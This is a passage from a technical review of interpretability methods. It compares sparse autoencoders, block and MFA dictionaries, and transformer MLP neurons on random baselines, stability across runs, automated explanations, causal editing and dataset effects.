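A test should also measure side effects. The RAVEL score that Korznikov and colleagues used averages how well an edit changes the targeted attribute and how well it preserves the others. For example, an edit that moves Paris to Japan should change the model's answer about the country, but the model should still answer that people in Paris speak French. Editing a unit that is too large may change both answers.

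The comparison also depends on the task. Peng and colleagues argue in a position paper that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. In one large evaluation they discuss, SAEs failed to beat classifiers trained on raw activations across 113 detection tasks. They attribute this to a reconstruction containing less information than the original. Performance on detection therefore depends on how much information a decomposition keeps, whatever its units look like. Performance on a discovery task, such as finding which concepts predict that people will click on a headline, depends more on whether the units match concepts people can recognise.

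### Automated explanations

Automated tests score how well a short description predicts when a unit is active. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from up to 15 examples, then tested the description on 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 random texts that did not.

This favours units that one phrase can describe. An SAE atom for "March" is easier to describe than a block that contains all the months in order, so a dictionary that splits the months into twelve atoms could score higher, even though the block also captures their order. One could correct this by also testing whether the description predicts the position within the block, such as which month a text mentions.

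Random negative examples also make the test easy. Ma and colleagues used harder examples for latents that seemed to detect reasoning. When inserted words alone didn't activate a latent, they had a language model try to disprove the explanation. The model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. No latent they examined met all their criteria for a reasoning feature.

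The explanations are still informative within one trained model. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable atoms, which reappeared in almost every training run, had 4.5 times as many perfect scores as unstable atoms, which almost never reappeared. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of descriptions of unstable atoms and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from the description alone.

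### Random baselines

A score means little unless we know what the method would score without finding anything the network had learned. One baseline is the method's score on a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained models with randomised copies. The scores for explanations and reconstruction were similar in many settings, though the gap was larger in small models.

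A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find latents that respond to one token and are easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, the explanation scores fell almost to chance. They also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In trained networks this number rose in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract, but in random networks the latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens.

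A second baseline randomises part of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random atoms throughout training.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each atom move, but only while its cosine with its random starting direction is at least 0.8.

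They report that these baselines nearly matched the trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing on RAVEL. The causal editing score comes from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. Its encoder is trained freely, and its atoms can turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction.

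The stricter baselines did worse than trained SAEs on reconstruction and causal editing. At 160 active latents, a trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen version 79%, the frozen encoder 60% and the frozen decoder 58%. On causal editing, trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, while the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63. But when detecting a concept from one latent, even the frozen decoder could equal the trained SAE, at 0.70 with 225 active latents. The gap between them was wider when the classifier could combine five latents. With so many latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so detection from one latent is poor evidence that a dictionary has learned anything. Reconstruction and causal editing are better at distinguishing trained SAEs from frozen ones.

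The same idea can apply to other geometries. For blocks, the baseline could be a dictionary of random subspaces. For MFA, it could use randomly chosen activations as centroids and random directions as loadings.

### Agreement between training runs

Another check is whether a method finds the same parts in different training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition but not a list of the features the model truly uses. In their work on atomic features, Peng and colleagues found much better agreement in small dictionaries for Google's text-embedding model:

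| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents | Matched in another run |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% |

Such figures are comparable only when the width, sparsity and matching rule are the same. A common rule pairs atoms from two runs one to one and counts the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter rule, which requires the encoder weights to produce the same pairing and to have a cosine similarity above 0.7 too. One-to-one pairing may matter little, since Gerasimov and colleagues obtained almost the same set of matched atoms when they let several atoms match the same partner.

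Agreement between runs can reveal problems that explanation scores miss, such as when an SAE has been trained on a random network. It should also flag the soft-frozen baseline. If two of the baseline's atoms, from different runs, start in unrelated random directions and turn as far as the baseline allows towards the same concept, the cosine between them is only about 0.36, well below the threshold.

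But this check is biased towards small dictionaries and coarse descriptions. If two runs find the same subspace with different axes, comparing atoms one by one would also count the block as unstable. Using the average squared cosine between the two subspaces avoids this. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.004 for random three-dimensional blocks in DINOv3. Matching units by the tokens that activate them makes it possible to compare atoms, blocks and MFA regions on the same scale.

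### A protocol for a fair comparison

A comparison of an SAE, a block-sparse featurizer and MFA could proceed as follows:

1. Give each method the same number of decoder columns and active coordinates. With 24,576 columns and 48 active, this means 24,576 atoms, 8,192 blocks of three with 16 active, or 512 MFA regions with a centroid and 47 loadings each. Since MFA usually has far fewer loadings, include a version with ten loadings and about 2,230 regions.
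2. Train all methods on the same activations, with the same normalisation and the same number of trial settings. A method tuned over fifty runs has an advantage over one tuned over five.
3. Set a fidelity floor on the most demanding relevant task, and drop any version whose reconstructions fall below it. Compare the description lengths of the rest under two coding schemes.
4. Train random baselines alongside each method, and repeat everything with at least three seeds. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reading the gap between method and baseline separately for each measure instead of combining the gaps into one verdict.
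5. Score whole units, meaning latents, blocks and regions. Also score groups of SAE atoms that tend to be active together, with the same number of dimensions as a block. Otherwise the SAE loses points for splitting a concept that a simple grouping step would put back together.
6. Finish with a causal task that played no part in training or tuning. Choose the units on one set of prompts and test them on another. Include a concept with unordered values, such as countries, and one with ordered values, such as months. Report the side effects and the number of dimensions changed, and compare with a random unit of the same size.

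If blocks do better on months and single atoms do better on countries, the network may represent the two kinds of concept differently, and a score averaged over both would not show this.

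## Deciding whether to use the network's own neurons instead

Researchers began learning dictionaries largely because individual neurons seemed unreadable. Several studies from late 2026 argue that most neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, are readable. If so, these layers, which alternate with attention, already have a decomposition that needs no training and has no reconstruction error.

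In many current language models, a neuron computes two scores from the activation x in the residual stream and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), with SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here g and u are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron adds a fixed vector w, scaled by a, to the residual stream. The first score acts as a gate. If the scores are 4 and −2, a is −7.9, but if the first score is −4, a is only 0.14. Because the second score can be positive or negative, a neuron can act strongly with either sign. Researchers call the two signs its poles and often describe them separately.

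### Polysemantic neurons reconsidered

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, withdrew evidence for superposition that he had helped to publish. One InceptionV1 neuron is known for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Leiphone's Chinese account of the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, fox faces, flames and the spray from fireboats activate the same pole of the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels activate the other.

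Cammarata partly blames the tools for the earlier reading. Researchers used to generate an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 had been trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so these images tended to include whiskers and fur even when the neuron didn't depend on them. Cammarata's team generated images that activated the neuron more as real images do, and examined both poles.

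According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons in a second example detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which include many cars. The network had seemed to be storing a car detector's signal across these neurons even though they were unrelated to cars. If it were, one would expect a later neuron to recover the car signal from their combined activity, but Cammarata found none.

The other cause is the architecture, which overloaded InceptionV1's later layers. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with more modern components, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. This is good evidence that architecture affects readability, but it doesn't show how the original model's neurons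 became unreadable. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and followed its least readable neurons, which seemed to gradually begin responding to related concepts.

He calls this spreading "recursive generalization". One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". One can connect almost any two things by a chain of plausible steps, so watching the steps occur during training is much better evidence than inventing a chain afterwards. Even then, somebody who sees the neuron fire still has to work out which of the patterns it detects caused it.

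Leiphone also describes a direct test of superposition, in which Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons covered broader categories instead of mixing unrelated things. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. But curves are common in photographs, and superposition appeared in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues only when concepts were sparse. A layer that represents thousands of rare concepts would be a harder test.

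Cammarata found that SAE latents in InceptionV1 responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suspects that the superposed features SAEs seem to uncover may be artefacts of the method. But *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an earlier paper on the same model, describes SAEs that split some polysemantic neurons into parts with a clearer meaning. Both results could be right for different neurons, so neither shows whether neurons or SAE latents are the better unit throughout the model.

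Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B mainly do a single job, though many also respond to a few closely connected things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. A neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two single-job poles, so the share of neurons with only one job could be well below 90%.

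In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, far fewer than in newer results. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from each.

### How many neurons a token needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

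*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong by inneratom-ai (2026), qualifies the first figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, but did not prune a shared expert that processes every token. If the shared expert is counted, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same loss.

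inneratom-ai then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The rise was about sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite.

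The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama used 64 to 256 latents in one layer. The comparison is loose because those SAEs describe the residual stream and mostly left 11 to 16% of its variance unexplained. But it shows that a network can have readable neurons and still need thousands of them per layer to account for one token.

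A single behaviour may need far fewer neurons than predicting arbitrary text, which draws on many behaviours at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to trace which units affect an output, and found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE latents. On one task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

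### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's job by the computation it takes part in, not by whether the texts that activate it look alike. When a neuron fires, they trace the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that use its output. They call this a subcircuit, and group similar subcircuits into modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons remain polysemantic even by this standard.

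AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
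- A model wrote new text from the description, and this activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test easy, as it does for SAE latents. The simulation is more convincing because the description has to capture how strongly the neuron fires and whether that matters to the model. However, the 73% applies only to strong activations. The new texts show that something in the description activates the neuron, but they can't rule out causes missing from the description.

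### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron may fire on unrelated inputs and still have the same effect on the output each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore examine what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. An automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention the name. The neuron's activation is negative in these cases, so it adds a positive multiple of −w.

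To interpret these vectors, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian records how much each coordinate of a later activation changes in response to a small change in each coordinate of an earlier one. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many tokens and uses the result to translate a vector into words. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version to address noisy gradients from some tokens, which corrupt the average.

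Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's 90% concerns the inputs that activate a neuron, so this result doesn't confirm it. By their measure, the John neuron contributes one concept, but someone using it to detect discussions of hacking would also find discussions of the Bible. The lens may also miss a contribution that no word expresses well.

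They also tested whether a vector means the same thing in different layers, by moving the outputs of neurons from one layer to another. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons throughout a model. Neurons can be interpreted individually, but making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

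Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with trained tools in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. An agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words their outputs made more likely. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs have the same weakness when the target is known in advance.

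Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Each of these vectors is a direction in the residual stream, so a user can try them before training a dictionary. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, because the auditor could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. An SAE allows this comparison only if the same dictionary fits both models.

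### Why the residual stream is different

Most dictionaries for language models describe the residual stream, whose coordinates, unlike neurons, have no fixed meaning. If you rotate the stream and adjust the weights around it to match, every neuron keeps the same activation, but its vector w rotates with the stream.

Shone and Dunlap describe an "approximately fixed basis", in which a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer, but they did not show that the coordinates of the residual stream are interpretable. The neurons do supply a large set of candidate directions. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

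In principle, one could use these vectors as a dictionary. The activation at any layer is the sum of the token's initial vector, the outputs of attention and the contributions aw of all the neurons in earlier layers. The coefficients a are known exactly. But the sum has far too many terms to count as a sparse code, and it doesn't break up the outputs of attention.

There are 112 of these vectors for every dimension, so most of them can't be perpendicular. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks near full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The stream needs compression much more, and superposition in both places would create too much interference. Correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than the extra superposition saved. On this view, we should expect the neurons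 to be readable even though the residual stream needs dictionaries.

Even within the feed-forward layers, readable neurons would not be enough to determine how concepts are arranged. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways other than superposition that neurons can become polysemantic. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, each halfway between the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron. Nonlinear representations can also make neurons polysemantic.

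A neuron with one clear job can also cover one part of a manifold. Each curve detector in InceptionV1 has a simple description, but together the detectors cover a closed curve that a single block can represent in full. When Cammarata reduced the layer to ten neurons, one broad detector replaced ten narrow ones, so how much of the manifold each neuron covers can depend on how many neurons are available. Counting modes wouldn't reveal the manifold, since each detector could have just one mode.

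Suppose a layer has one neuron for each day of the week. Descriptions of the seven neurons could all be accurate without showing that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. To find that out, one would have to compare when the neurons fire or where their output vectors point, much as Bhalla and colleagues do with SAE atoms. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, reports that Cammarata considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

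### Whether the dataset makes neurons look readable

Researchers describe a neuron from the texts they run through the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of texts therefore matters a great deal. An explanation is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and it should at least be more informative than reading the prompt. The post proposes tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, tokens that cause odd behaviour, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

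Texts written to activate a neuron more strongly than anything in a large corpus partly answer this question. But they are based on a description of the neuron, so this method searches for more examples of a function already known. The proposed tests could reveal functions that never appear in ordinary text, and these may matter most for safety work.

The mixture-of-experts results show that a neuron's apparent selectivity can depend on which tokens it is measured on. inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. In two models, grouping the same tokens with k-means made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity there came from the sorting. This result may not extend to the model that Tigges and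 colleagues studied, where the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity.

This objection also applies to SAE latents. A latent can seem to represent one concept on one corpus and respond to something else on another, and which latents the SAE learns also depends on its training corpus. A fair comparison would describe neurons and latents using one set of texts and test the descriptions on very different texts.

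Other replies concern how much the findings matter. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. That could be true even if a high share of neurons are readable, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

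### Geometry in the data and in the computation

In 2025 Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq raised an objection that applies to every method that decomposes activations alone. The structure of activations partly reflects the structure of the data, so a method can find a clear pattern that the network doesn't use in its computation.

Suppose a network receives the time as a point on the 24-hour clock but only has to output how close it is to noon. Its later weights use the axis from midnight to noon and ignore the axis from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. The activations still form a circle because the inputs do. A two-dimensional block would reconstruct them exactly and pass every test of stability. Yet half the variance it explains has no effect on the output, which is the same for 6 a.m. and 6 p.m.

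Regularities in text also explain at least part of the structure in three real examples. The months form a ring in word embeddings, even though the embeddings do no arithmetic. GPT-2 has rings of weekdays and months, although it answers questions about them little better than chance. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can produce latents that are easy to describe.

Neurons are less exposed to the objection because the architecture determines their axes regardless of the data. Each neuron is also a step in the computation, with known input and output weights. But a neuron can still respond to a regularity that later layers ignore, so knowing what activates it is not enough to show how the network uses it. The studies that follow a neuron's output therefore provide stronger evidence than those that only examine the texts that activate it.

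Causal tests answer the objection for a particular shape. In the clock example, moving the activation from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. would leave the output unchanged, showing that the network doesn't use that axis. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku passed such a test, since moving the activation along it changed where the model broke the line. These tests cover only the changes somebody thinks to make. Another approach decomposes the weights instead of the activations. It writes the weight matrices as sums of simple parts and looks for a set in which most parts have no effect when the network processes any given input. In the clock example, the weights that read the activation contain only one direction, so the unused axis wouldn't appear as part of the computation. Linsefors cites one such method, Goodfire's VPD, which found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there are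 neurons. This fits the view that those layers don't need superposition, but these methods still use data to decide which parts are active, so they could miss a part needed only for rare inputs.
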